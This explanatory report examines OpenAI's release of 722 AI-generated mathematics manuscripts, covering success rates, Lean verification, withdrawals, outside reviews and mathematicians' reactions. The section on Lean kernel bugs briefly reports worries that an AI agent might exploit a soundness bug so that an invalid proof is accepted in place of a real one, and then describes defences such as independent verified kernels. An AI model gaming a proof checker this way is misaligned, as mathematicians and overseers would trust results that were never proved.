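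The model's counterexample is in only nine dimensions, where the conjecture allows ten pieces. With Bondarenko's limit of five points per piece, a set of 51 points would be enough to disprove it. Such a set is hard to find because a space with fewer dimensions has less room for points that are all far apart. The conjecture could still be true in dimensions four to eight.

The general form of Borsuk's conjecture had been disproved 33 years earlier. The open problem was to find the lowest dimension in which it fails, and the model has narrowed the possibilities without settling the answer. This partial result makes it hard to say how many problems the model has solved.

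### How many did it solve?

OpenAI describes the 372 results as ones that "either resolve or make substantial progress on" open problems, according to Slashdot. Applying the percentages that Leech and colleagues give for full solutions and special cases gives these approximate numbers:

| | Share of the 372 | Number | Share of the 4,000 tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solutions | 63% | 234 | 5.9% |
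| Solutions to special cases | 27% | 100 | 2.5% |
| Other | 10% | 38 | 0.9% |
| All | 100% | 372 | 9.3% |

Partial progress can be important. Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers by the method taught in schools takes about n³ steps. Decades of work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and one of the manuscripts lowers it to 9/4, or 2.25. This is a big improvement, but it doesn't settle whether the exponent could be as low as 2, as many computer scientists suspect. The result about colouring the plane is also partial. Mathematicians already knew that seven colours are enough and that four are not. If five are not enough either, the answer must be six or seven.

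Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples, or 21% of the results. In May, experts had said that a proof would have been richer than the unit-distance counterexample. That criticism applied less in October, since the other 294 results are not counterexamples.

The 9.3% success rate also mixes two units, because it divides 372 families by the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave the model, and one family can answer several problems. If OpenAI's list included Max-Cut, Vertex Cover and the Unique Games Conjecture as separate problems, the model solved all three, but their family adds only one to the total. The true rate would then be somewhat higher.

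### Choosing the problems

OpenAI did not explain in its 6 October post how it chose the 4,000 problems. Leech and colleagues call them "major" open problems. They also find that the release includes apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models have ranked as the most important in mathematics on the website Proof Atlas.

Even if the model tried all 500 of the top problems, it succeeded on 18% of them, about twice its overall rate. It would then have succeeded on 282 of the other 3,500 problems, or 8%. If it tried fewer than 500, its success rate on the top problems was higher still. The comparison is rough, since one family may account for several entries on the list, but it suggests that the famous problems were no harder for the model than the obscure ones.

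One possible reason is that a famous problem usually has a precise statement and a large literature of partial results, which a model can read much faster than a person. Obscure problems may be vaguely stated or have nothing to build on. OpenAI may also have put more effort into the famous ones, as it probably did for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

### What people contributed

Dent reported that most of the results took only one prompt each, so people helped the model far less than they had with Navier–Stokes.

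The number 372 reflects OpenAI's judgment as well as the model's ability. People chose the problems and decided which answers were good enough to publish. A model can write a convincing proof that is wrong, and with 4,000 problems this one probably wrote a lot of them. If OpenAI had used a looser filter, the release would have been larger and contained more errors.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, complained that OpenAI's account was too vague to assess. OpenAI referred to using the same procedure with an unreleased model. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) asked whether this meant that the model had written each proof in one go and then checked it in Lean, or had alternated between writing and checking. The difference matters because a system that depends on constant feedback from Lean might be much less useful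 in subjects where no program can check the answer.

Marcus also wrote that nothing was known about the failure rate. That was too strong, since OpenAI had published statistics on the number of attempts. But mathematicians can't tell from an overall rate which kinds of problem the model tends to fail on, and knowing that would be more useful to anyone deciding what to work on next.

### Why 9% when it had been 45%?

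The choice of problems alone could account for the drop from the earlier rate. Suppose the same model solves 45% of problems like those in the earlier test and 5% of harder ones. If 430 of the 4,000 October problems, about a ninth, were like the earlier ones, it would solve about 193 of those and about 179 of the 3,570 harder ones, for a total of 372.

These proportions are invented, but the example shows how easily a company could change its success rate without changing its model. If OpenAI had dropped half the harder problems, the rate would have been 283 out of 2,215, or about 13%.

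The August results, from a version of Astra, raise the same difficulty. In *OpenAI, updated* (Persiflage, 2026), posted on 23 August, Calegari passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get its ten solutions. That would be a rate of 2%, which Calegari thought was within the expected range. The rumour is too weak to show that OpenAI's models became four or five times better at research mathematics in two months. Calegari did not know how reliable the source was, and a commenter on the post had heard that OpenAI also had plenty of unreleased results, which would raise the August rate. To measure the improvement, OpenAI would have to give both models the same problems, with the same number of attempts at each.

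## How have the proofs been checked?

Computers have checked many of the proofs in the October release, specialists have studied some of the others, and OpenAI has repaired or withdrawn several papers. If a Lean proof covers a paper's main theorem, that theorem is correct. Most of the 722 manuscripts have no such proof, so readers must rely on the written argument and on whoever has examined it. In the repository's introduction, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, OpenAI warned that the manuscripts were at different stages of verification and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". It withdrew three manuscripts the next day.

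### How many have a Lean proof?

Estimates range from about a third to 45%. The lowest comes from Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on AI and mathematics.

| Date (2026) | Source | Share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 October | Leech and colleagues | 42% | Results with a complete Lean proof |
| 11 November | Quanta Magazine | About a third | Results with a formal proof |
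| 12 November | Xena | About 45% | Manuscripts with some Lean code |

The highest figure includes manuscripts whose code covers only part of the paper. Kevin Buzzard, who writes the Xena blog, counts 290 theorems with Lean code, but in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. That leaves about 252, or 35% of the 722 manuscripts, which agrees with Quanta's estimate. The calculation is slightly rough because it compares theorems with manuscripts.

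If the 42% also refers to manuscripts, it comes to about 303, more than 252. So some of those "complete" Lean proofs probably prove only a lesser result in the paper. The best figure for main theorems is about 35%, as of mid-November. It may have risen since, because OpenAI promised to add more formalizations as it obtained them.

OpenAI never claimed that every Lean file covered a main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that the company decided to publish while some formalizations were unfinished and included whatever it had.

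### A Lean proof of something else

Buzzard gives the example of paper 194, which claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960. The conjecture concerns multiplicity, a whole number that measures how complicated a shape is at a given point. A smooth curve has multiplicity 1 at every point. The curve y² = x³ has a sharp tip at the origin, where its multiplicity is 2, the lowest degree of any term in the equation.

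Algebraists describe the shape near a point with a ring, a set whose elements you can add, subtract and multiply. Lech conjectured, roughly, that the multiplicity never falls when you extend one such ring to another in a well-behaved way. OpenAI claims in its paper to prove this in every dimension and for any kind of number.

The main theorem in the Lean code for paper 194 is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls the Lean proof an impressive achievement in itself, and the corollary is now proved beyond reasonable doubt. The conjecture still depends on the written argument, so a specialist has to read the rest of the paper. Someone who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily think a computer had checked all of it.

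### Do the other statements match?

For the remaining 252 or so theorems, the code contains a statement meant to be the paper's main result. When Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, nobody had confirmed that these formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet done this systematically, but stressed that he had no reason to expect any of them to fail.

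If each statement took an hour, one expert could check 252 of them in a little over six weeks of full-time work. Some would take minutes and others much longer, depending on how many definitions the code adds to those in Mathlib, Lean's main library.

A successful proof is also some evidence that the formal statement is right. Buzzard's example is the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom Math had recently formalized. The classification is a complete list of these groups, including 26 exceptional ones called the sporadic groups. About 5,600 lines of the code contain the definitions needed to understand the statement. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, and he thought by far the strongest evidence for the statement was that Axiom's code proved it.

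Most mistakes in those definitions would make this theorem impossible to prove. If one definition accidentally described a different group, for example, the real sporadic group would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false.

Other mistakes make a theorem easier to prove, and the proof would still compile. So how much evidence a successful proof provides depends on which kind of mistake is possible, and somebody has to work that out for each statement.

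Another reason for caution is that a Meta paper from May, which claimed to formalize 26 mathematics textbooks, was riddled with errors, according to Quanta. AI systems improved greatly over the summer, and independent experts told Quanta that they were satisfied with Axiom's recent formalizations. OpenAI produced its code after that improvement. The code most likely matches the papers in nearly every case where OpenAI meant it to, but checking the 252 statements would be worth the effort.

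### Could Lean itself be wrong?

Lean itself had bugs in the summer. A soundness bug is a mistake in the kernel, Lean's core program, that causes it to accept an invalid proof. One such bug can be enough to prove anything. For example, if the kernel accepted a proof that 0 = 1, multiplying both sides by any number n would give 0 = n, so all numbers would be equal.

On 1 and 24 August, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, published accounts of bugs in its kernel. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that AI agents had become very good at finding such bugs. Some people also worried that an agent might exploit a bug because that was easier than writing the proof it had been asked for. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, has never seen an agent try this without being told to. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) dismisses reports of sneaky agents as publicity stunts.

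The usual protection is to check the same proof with several kernels written by different people. A false proof then gets through only if it can exploit a bug in every one. On 15 October, de Moura announced that Lean now came with four additional kernels, and that users could run them all with one command.

One of the four, con-leche, also comes with a proof that it is consistent. Anthropic's Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts is true in a model built from set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. This rules out programming mistakes in the kernel's checking method. The proof assumes that set theory contains no contradictions, as nearly all mathematicians do.

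The program that turns con-leche's code into something a computer can run could still have a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate the kernel into Rust, another programming language, and to prove that the translation follows the same method. The two versions are unlikely to share a bug of this kind.

These checks are fast enough for routine use. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. When Levent Alpöge published a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, mathematicians used con-leche to help verify it. OpenAI's Lean code is public, so anyone who doubts it can run the same kernels on it. The August bugs are therefore a poor reason to distrust the October proofs.

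### The sign error

On 7 October, less than a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the cause was a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

A wrong sign can invalidate a proof that depends on two quantities not cancelling. In an invented example, a paper constructs an object by dividing by a + b, having calculated that a and b are both 3. If b is actually −3, then a + b is zero, so the division is impossible and the object doesn't exist. A second paper that relies on this object also fails, even if its own reasoning is correct.

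"Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds", one of the withdrawn manuscripts, deals with a case of the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium problems. The conjecture is, roughly, that certain features of a shape defined by polynomial equations always come from smaller shapes inside it that are also defined by polynomial equations. Weil classes are such features on abelian varieties, the higher-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves. Judging by its title, the manuscript claimed to prove the conjecture for these classes on some eight-dimensional abelian varieties.

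The manuscript is dated 18 September, three days before OpenAI announced that the model had resolved more than 100 problems, so that count may include a failed proof.

Buzzard notes that none of the three had a Lean version. A full formalization would have exposed the error, because the step with the wrong sign would not have compiled. But this area is hard to formalize. Mathlib still lacks some definitions needed even to state the Hodge conjecture, including the cycle class map, which connects a smaller shape to the feature it produces.

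Mathlib's uneven coverage probably affects the rest of the release as well. If OpenAI mostly formalized proofs in subjects that Mathlib covers well, the unchecked manuscripts are concentrated in subjects it covers badly. The Lean proofs would then be weak evidence of the error rate among those manuscripts, even though the same model produced both.

### Other corrections

OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts on the same day. Leech and colleagues describe all 14 revisions as repairs, but the changes varied in importance. OpenAI listed repairs to proofs, corrected statements, clearer hypotheses and dependencies, and one out-of-date citation.

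A repaired proof still establishes the original theorem. A correction to the theorem's statement can matter more to other mathematicians, because some may have planned to use the original version. A list of the papers each proof relies on lets readers find out which other proofs fail when one paper turns out to be wrong.

OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 manuscripts, or 2.4% of the release. The withdrawals were 0.4% of the release, or about 0.8% of the roughly 400 manuscripts that had no Lean code. These are minimum figures from the first day, when nobody could have read more than a small part of the release. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he suspected people would find more errors. He was not surprised that one mistake had affected three papers.

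An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would try to correct errors promptly and would withdraw any paper it could not repair, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), from the Chinese finance site 金融界. The spokesperson called this an iterative process, as with other research manuscripts. Authors do often revise preprints, but usually only one or two at a time, so colleagues can keep track of the changes. Someone who wants to build on a large part of this release has to watch hundreds of papers.

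### The zeros of the zeta function

The model's theorem that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8 is among the best-checked results. Its Lean statement is only nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, which leaves little room for a mistake in the statement. Leech and colleagues also link to an independent replication of the check.

Alpöge's proof of the full Riemann hypothesis then confirmed the theorem in another way, so this part of OpenAI's result would be true even if the original proof had a mistake.

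Alpöge's proof does not confirm the manuscript's claims about Dirichlet L-functions and Siegel zeros. Leech and colleagues describe the nine-line statement as being about the zeta function, so the Lean check may not cover those claims either. Whether specialists can follow the argument therefore matters more for this part of the paper.

On 19 October, Terence Tao published a sketch of the proof that Siegel zeros don't exist, and other mathematicians discussed it in the comments. A sketch sets out the main steps and leaves out most of the calculations. This lets number theorists judge whether the strategy makes sense, then look for errors in the steps where they are most likely. A sketch might not reveal a mistake like the sign error, which could be in any of the calculations.

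### Hilbert's tenth problem

The model's answer to Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions is harder to check because its two supporting manuscripts were still unconfirmed on 10 October. One is "A pointwise 2-converse for elliptic curves with rational two-torsion". The other is about modularity, which links equations to highly symmetric functions and which Andrew Wiles used to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

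Some proofs in the withdrawn papers also depended on another paper in the release. If each of the three manuscripts independently had a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all three were correct would be 0.95³, or about 86%. The 95% is invented to illustrate why a result that relies on several unchecked papers is less certain than any one of them.

The file for the elliptic-curve paper is dated 7 October, the day after the release. OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts that day, and this was probably one of them. The revision could have been anything from a repaired proof to a corrected citation, so it isn't a reason to reject the result. But anyone who started checking the proof on 6 October would have needed to look at the new version too.

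A specialist in one of these subjects could confirm one manuscript but be unable to judge the others, so several people may have to divide up the work of confirming the whole result. They also have to check that each theorem is used exactly as its paper states it, because a proof can fail by applying a correct theorem to a case the theorem doesn't cover.

### Reading and rewriting the manuscripts

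A single manuscript can also be hard for specialists to read, as Dana Moshkovitz found with the Unique Games proof. She describes how the proof is supposed to work, but her description isn't a referee's report.

On 24 October, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invited students, researchers and enthusiasts to improve OpenAI's write-ups through a community project, *oai-math-revised*. They said the write-ups could be hard to understand and have incomplete citations. They also asked for volunteers to review the revisions in each subject.

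The project is meant to improve the papers, and revising them could also help to check them. Anyone who rewrites a step in their own words has to work out why it is true, and may find that it is false. But a student who only tidies up the language could easily miss a gap, so a revised paper is more trustworthy only if its reviser followed the argument.

### Are human papers more reliable?

Human proofs can also remain uncertain for years. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. For example, 11 is 3 + 3 + 5. The first version had problems, and the corrected argument grew to more than 500 pages. Quanta reports that a formal verification was finished by 10 November 2026.

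Axiom found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers while formalizing the classification of finite simple groups. Those papers had been peer reviewed and still averaged about two errors each, so the 14 revisions to OpenAI's manuscripts are not unusual in themselves.

These figures don't provide an error rate to compare with OpenAI's. The classification is exceptionally long and complicated, and a computer had checked every line of the relevant arguments. Most of OpenAI's manuscripts had been public for only a day when the company revised 14 of them. The 96 errors also didn't invalidate any main result, whereas OpenAI's sign error invalidated three papers.

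A fair comparison would formalize a random sample of OpenAI's unformalized manuscripts and a random sample of human preprints on similar subjects, then count how many main theorems in each were confirmed. This would have been far too much work a year ago, but it is becoming practical. Anthropic needed 11 days to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in September, and by 9 November its researchers could do it in 30 hours.

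## Did OpenAI follow the advice?

OpenAI followed some of the advice. The company published its results a week after the recommendations appeared, disclosed how many problems it had tried and later pledged money for people to study the proofs. But it defended its use of private models, put the papers in its own repository and published the prompts for only ten results. In its post of 6 October, OpenAI said only that it had "drawn on" the group's advice.

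| AGMAI's request | Verdict | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use | Not met | Said it was important to continue |
| Release results as soon as possible | Met | Published them 15 days after announcing them |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Not met | Used its own GitHub repository |
| Make papers permanently citable and record changes | Partly met | Kept old versions public and gave each paper a citation block |
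| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for each result | Partly met | Did so for ten of the 372 results |
| Give the time and cost for each result | Partly met | Gave one average for all of them |
| Report the failures and explain the choice of problems | Partly met | Gave a total of about 4,000 attempted problems, but did not explain the choice in its post |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Partly met | Supplied Lean proofs of the main theorem for about 35% of the manuscripts |
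| Cite earlier ideas and write readable papers | Partly met | Included long bibliographies, but promised to do better next time |
| Pay for human understanding through existing non-profits | Partly met | Pledged $5 million, with the Simons Foundation overseeing the awards |

OpenAI had little time to act on the recommendations. Most of the manuscripts with known dates are from before 29 September, when AGMAI published its advice. OpenAI was consulting the group privately and may have heard some of the advice earlier, but it had probably finished much of the writing by then. It could have delayed the release to improve the papers, but AGMAI had also asked for the results as soon as possible.

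### Private models

Near the end of its post, OpenAI rejected AGMAI's opening request. It said that continuing to evaluate its internal models on mathematics and other sciences was important for developing tools for those fields faster. It also said it was working to release the model responsibly.

That is a good reason to test models, but OpenAI could do so without taking anybody's research topic if it used questions whose authors had already solved them in private, as First Proof did. Such questions are in short supply, though. Each round of First Proof had only ten, and OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems.

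OpenAI has done more to widen access to the models it sells. Its *Science* news page lists a 16 November offer of free access to its frontier models for 200,000 researchers, twice as many as in August. If GPT-6.2 Astra is a finished version of the internal model, those researchers may now have roughly what OpenAI had in September; otherwise they are still behind.

### Where the papers are

GitHub has some of the features AGMAI wanted. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that OpenAI promised to keep every earlier version of a paper public, so readers can compare a repaired proof with the original. Other authors can cite the paper using the citation block.

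But the owner of a GitHub repository can delete it. The papers would probably survive, because anyone can make a copy, but citations to the original address would stop working. AGMAI wanted a permanent identifier to prevent this, and a citation block doesn't guarantee one.

OpenAI said it was still exploring community-hosted alternatives that would meet the group's guidelines. It may have had trouble finding one because arXiv, the best-known preprint server, normally expects human authors to take responsibility for a paper's contents. Most of these papers had no author who understood them.

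OpenAI did not move the manuscripts quickly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reported on 16 October that OpenAI's repository held 719 of them, the original 722 minus the three withdrawn papers. Xena was still directing readers to the repository on 12 November, and OpenAI does not appear to have moved the manuscripts since.

### Prompts, costs and failures

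OpenAI's failure to publish more of its prompts is hard to excuse. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt, so OpenAI needed to publish only a few hundred prompts, which would have been much less work than preparing 722 manuscripts. OpenAI may have wanted to keep its prompting methods from competitors, but it did not give this as a reason in its post. It also did not name the model there, calling it only an "internal frontier model".

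OpenAI has a better case for withholding the model's full reasoning, because a competitor could use it to train another model. But AGMAI asked only for a summary. Leech and colleagues complain that OpenAI called its ten summaries "reasoning traces", a term that suggests a much fuller record.

OpenAI said that each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. An average can hide large differences. In a hypothetical case where 370 of the results took two hours each and the other two took 188 hours each, the average would still be three. Constantin reports that two results did not follow OpenAI's standard procedure: the theorem on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties, which are abelian varieties with many extra symmetries. A mathematician who wanted to try a similar problem would need to know how much computing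 each of those two took.

OpenAI did better at reporting failures. It gave the total number of problems attempted, so it didn't have to decide which failures were comparable. Roughly 3,600 of those problems have no published result, but mathematicians don't know which ones. A list would be especially useful to students, who could see which problems the model had not yet solved.

### Citations and readability

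In *Cited by AGI*, DePue counts 16,576 references to 9,399 human authors in the manuscripts, an average of 23 per manuscript. The most cited author is Osamu Fujino, an algebraic geometer, with 120 citations in 37 manuscripts.

These totals are less impressive than they look, because related manuscripts often cite the same papers. The 37 manuscripts that cite Fujino belong to only 12 of the 372 families. Ben Morris, who proved earlier results about the Thorp shuffle, has 58 citations from two families. The count also doesn't show whether a manuscript cites the source of its main idea, since it could list 50 relevant papers and leave out the one whose argument it uses.

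OpenAI acknowledged that the papers needed work and committed to improving the citations, mathematical explanations and presentation in future releases. According to Constantin, a person had edited the zeta function paper to make it more readable. OpenAI could hardly have done this for all 722 manuscripts in a week, but it could have done it for the 20 or 30 most important ones.

AGMAI had also asked companies not to use mathematical results as marketing. Compliance with this request is too subjective to score, but the 6 October post was restrained. Apart from a link to the Navier–Stokes announcement, it did not mention any problem that the model had solved.

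### The money

On 6 October OpenAI promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programs on major AI-generated results, but did not say how much it would spend. Nine days later the Simons Foundation (2026), a New York charity that supports mathematics and science, announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians adapt to AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are its partners.

OpenAI pledged $5 million. EconoTimes notes that the announcements did not include a breakdown of the other $10 million between Anthropic and the foundation. Researchers will submit proposals, and the foundation will oversee the awards. OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the recipients AI tools and computing resources.

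This is close to what AGMAI recommended, since an established non-profit will run the awards and OpenAI will not choose the recipients. The foundation also knows the subject well and has helped pay for the development of Lean. OpenAI had already promised funding when it released the papers, although Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) presents the pledge as a response to criticism. Criticism may have affected the pledge's size or timing.

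If a postdoctoral researcher costs $100,000 a year, $5 million would pay for 50 years of work, enough for a month on each result with some money left for workshops. But the $15 million includes both money and resources, and it isn't clear how much of OpenAI's share is cash. The effort also covers AI-assisted research in general, so only part of the money is likely to go towards understanding the October results.

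The October announcements were pledges, and researchers still had to apply. OpenAI had not given a date for the workshops by 16 October, and there is no clear public evidence that any of the money has reached mathematicians.

### AGMAI's verdict

AGMAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion", according to Constantin, but did not rate it. The group also returned to the request that OpenAI had rejected, warning that companies' use of private models for mathematical research "risks creating a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the ...".

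The comment made it harder to assume that the group had endorsed the release. OpenAI had named AGMAI in the second paragraph of its post, and a reader could easily have concluded that nine eminent mathematicians were satisfied. AGMAI does not seem to have published a detailed assessment since, or any formal recommendations after those of 29 September. Mathematicians who want to know which parts of the advice OpenAI followed have to compare the recommendations with the post themselves.

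### A different procedure on 26 October

Less than three weeks after the release, OpenAI announced three more results and a different way of publishing them. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". The company had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organize groups to understand the results. The experts advised a different release strategy for each result.

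The result in mathematics concerns the Kakeya conjecture. A set that contains a line segment of length 1 in every direction can have zero volume, but the conjecture says it must still have the full dimension of the space around it. OpenAI proved this in all dimensions through local smoothing, a statement about how waves spread out over time.

The computer science result disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that, for some fixed δ above zero, no method can solve every 3SAT puzzle with n unknowns in about 2^(δn) steps. 3SAT is the logic puzzle that also appears in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. If the hypothesis is false, such a method exists for every δ above zero, however small. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*, points out that computer scientists rely on the hypothesis to estimate how long hard problems must take.

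OpenAI was candid in calling the manuscripts raw data, but that description is hard to reconcile with AGMAI's advice that companies should prepare proper papers before release. Under the new arrangement, OpenAI involved experts earlier, but those experts could end up doing the work that AGMAI had assigned to the company.

### The Yang–Mills review

The physics result shows how this worked in practice. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. The pure version includes gluons, the particles that carry the force, but not the quarks it acts on. Physicists have used the theory successfully for decades without being able to prove that its quantum version is mathematically well defined in three dimensions of space and one of time.

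One of the Millennium problems asks for a proof that the theory exists and has a mass gap, which means, roughly, that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI proved that the theory exists but left the mass gap open.

Five physicists and mathematicians reviewed the proof: Michael Douglas, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Gross, the chair, shared a Nobel Prize for work on the strong force. *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, from the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in Santa Barbara, describes pure Yang–Mills theory as one part of a larger set of claims. The others concern quantum chromodynamics, which adds quarks, and the Standard Model, which covers all known particles.

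The committee accepted the Yang–Mills proof in November but found two faults. According to its fourth statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the formal theorem OpenAI offered as a test was at first slightly too weak and did not establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

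Suppose somebody claims to have found a prime number and proves only that it is odd. The proof is valid, but 9 is also odd, so it doesn't show that the number is prime. If the number is 7, the claim is still true, and a stronger test will confirm it. Similarly, OpenAI's construction was right, but the original theorem did not show this.

This matters for the October release too, because nobody had systematically checked its Lean statements as of mid-November, according to Xena. If OpenAI's statement for one of its most important results was too weak, a few others could be as well. Quantum field theory is unusually hard to state in Lean, though, so the risk is probably lower for most of the others.

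The committee also found that the earlier work on which the construction rests "is not properly credited". It did not say in its statement whose work this was. Similar complaints had been made about the August results, as Scientific American had reported, and about the Navier–Stokes paper. Only 20 days before the announcement, OpenAI had promised to improve its citations. The new procedure did bring in experts who could find the omission, but a better literature search might have prevented it.

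### Holding back the proof

The committee did not publish the proof immediately. In the committee's second statement, on 3 November, Douglas and colleagues said they were still checking whether the definitions in the Lean code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They hoped to release the code the following week and promised a full day's notice before any release.

The committee's decision to withhold the material caused much controversy. In September, mathematicians had spent 15 days knowing that OpenAI had results they couldn't read, and now physicists were waiting for a proof that outside experts had but would not share. Its members argued that OpenAI had brought them an important claim, which the committee had a responsibility to check before distributing.

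On 25 November Douglas and colleagues still thought a short, fixed delay was worthwhile, because it let experts publish a proof with an explanation of what it established. The weak formal theorem supports this, since people who read only OpenAI's version could have misunderstood what it proved. But the committee decided that a group should not set the rules for its own delays. It released all the remaining material that day, marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems it knew about.

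The committee put the files in its own GitHub repository, where OpenAI could not change or remove them. In that respect, the Yang–Mills release came closer to AGMAI's advice than the October release had.

AGMAI had no visible part in the review. None of its nine members sits on the committee, and Douglas and colleagues do not mention the group in either statement. The closest connection is that Jaffe wrote the official description of the Yang–Mills problem for the Clay Mathematics Institute with Edward Witten, who belongs to AGMAI. Witten or other members may have advised OpenAI privately on its choice of experts, but there is no public evidence of it. The committee wants physicists to discuss future delays openly, preferably in a discussion organized by a professional society.

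## How did mathematicians respond, and what has changed for them?

Few mathematicians doubted that the October release was important. The debate was mainly about whether OpenAI should have tackled the problems at all and how it published the results. Some mathematicians called 6 October one of the greatest days in the history of their subject. Others accepted the results but thought OpenAI was damaging mathematics, and a new association urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. Some mathematicians have since begun planning changes to hiring, publication and training.

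### The first two days

On 8 October, Proofs and Prompts posted a collection of short reactions as a snapshot of mathematicians' "gut feeling". The site's hosts invited anyone to email a contribution and planned to accept more for another week. They printed names without universities or career stages to show that everyone was in the same situation. They did not explain in their introduction how they found the first contributors.

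Since people chose whether to write in, the collection shows the range of opinion but not how common each view was or whether students reacted differently from professors. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that The Verge gathered reactions from more than three dozen mathematicians, who used words such as "overwhelming" and "surreal".

Xiaolei Wu woke up on the last day of a national holiday in China to many messages containing the same PDF. Wu turned to the section on group theory and found almost all the major open problems in the field. One was whether Thompson's group F can be cut into finitely many pieces that you can shift around to make two complete copies of the group. Wu had often asked ChatGPT this question, and OpenAI's model had now proved that F can.

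The model had also proved the Boone–Higman conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that a group fits inside a simple group with a finite description exactly when a computer can always decide whether a product of the group's elements cancels out completely.

Some people were still telling Wu that the solved problems in their own fields were not so important. Wu had "already passed that stage".

### The case for celebration

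On 7 October, Aaronson wrote that the release day was "surely one of the biggest days in mathematical history", whether people felt thrilled, depressed or angry about it. Leech and colleagues suggest it may have been the biggest, and link to comments by Álvaro Lozano-Robledo and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge.

These judgments came before anyone had studied many of the proofs. Aaronson thought that nobody yet understood "just about any" of them. But mathematicians can recognize an important theorem from its statement, and the most famous results have held up well so far. The Unique Games proof has a Lean certificate, and other work has since confirmed the theorem about the zeros of the zeta function.

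Roman Sauer, who had found his own favourite trick in two of OpenAI's solutions, warned mathematicians not to retreat to whatever currently seems uniquely human, because that would leave them with a shrinking role. He wanted them to broaden their idea of what a mathematician does.

The model proved the conjecture that Dana Moshkovitz had spent much of her career on, so she had more reason than most to be upset. She found many of the paper's citations irrelevant and confusing. But she could imagine a "heavenly" future for people with creative ideas, which AI could help them check and carry out.

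### Good results, bad release

Henry Wilton cared about at least 13 of the problems on OpenAI's list. He did not dismiss the solutions, though a quick look suggested that the write-ups varied wildly in quality, and he expected checking and digesting them to take months. He called the release "a tsunami that we have no time to prepare for". His main objection was that open problems are a resource that mathematicians have built up over decades or centuries, and that they give a field its structure, its long-term goals and a way to measure progress.

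Wilton also complained that OpenAI had named no human authors, bypassed journals, and withheld basic information about how it chose the problems and how often the model failed. The complaint about failures was partly out of date, because OpenAI has disclosed how many problems the model tried.

The complaint about journals is harder to resolve. If each of the 722 manuscripts had gone to two referees, mathematicians would have had to write 1,444 reports on top of their usual work. Referees also send questions to authors, and for most of these papers nobody could have answered those questions. OpenAI could reasonably have found people to study a few dozen of the most important papers and then submitted those, but the journals could not have handled all 722.

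Wilton thought it unjust that companies had built valuable models on reasoning mathematicians had made freely available. That objection applies to any commercial model trained on published mathematics, however carefully the company releases its results.

Nicholas Williams was less angry than Wilton but felt a similar loss. He expected mathematicians to learn a lot from the papers, and pointed out that mathematicians also have to work out which conjectures are worth making. But the ability to solve problems had always set them apart, and he was sad to see that end.

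Six weeks later, the writing was still a major complaint. *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future* (Chu, 2026) reports on a panel at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 16 November. Michael Hopkins of Harvard said that the AI-generated papers "themselves are nonsense" and contained strange ideas. He probably meant that people couldn't follow the arguments, not that all the theorems were false, since computers had checked many of them. Tristan Buckmaster, whose dispute with OpenAI had begun in September, told the same audience that mathematics needs human understanding to be important.

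Harvard mathematicians were also divided over AI's role in research and teaching, according to Tang and Zhao (2026), who interviewed a dozen of them about the Navier–Stokes result. Melanie Matchett Wood, a member of AGMAI, wanted people to use AI to increase human understanding and not let knowledge "only be stored in machines".

### The call to stop working with OpenAI

The Association for Human Mathematics went much further than Wilton. In a statement on 7 October, it called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Terence Tao reposted the statement on his blog without giving his own opinion. He had also hosted AGMAI's announcement there, so the repost was not necessarily an endorsement.

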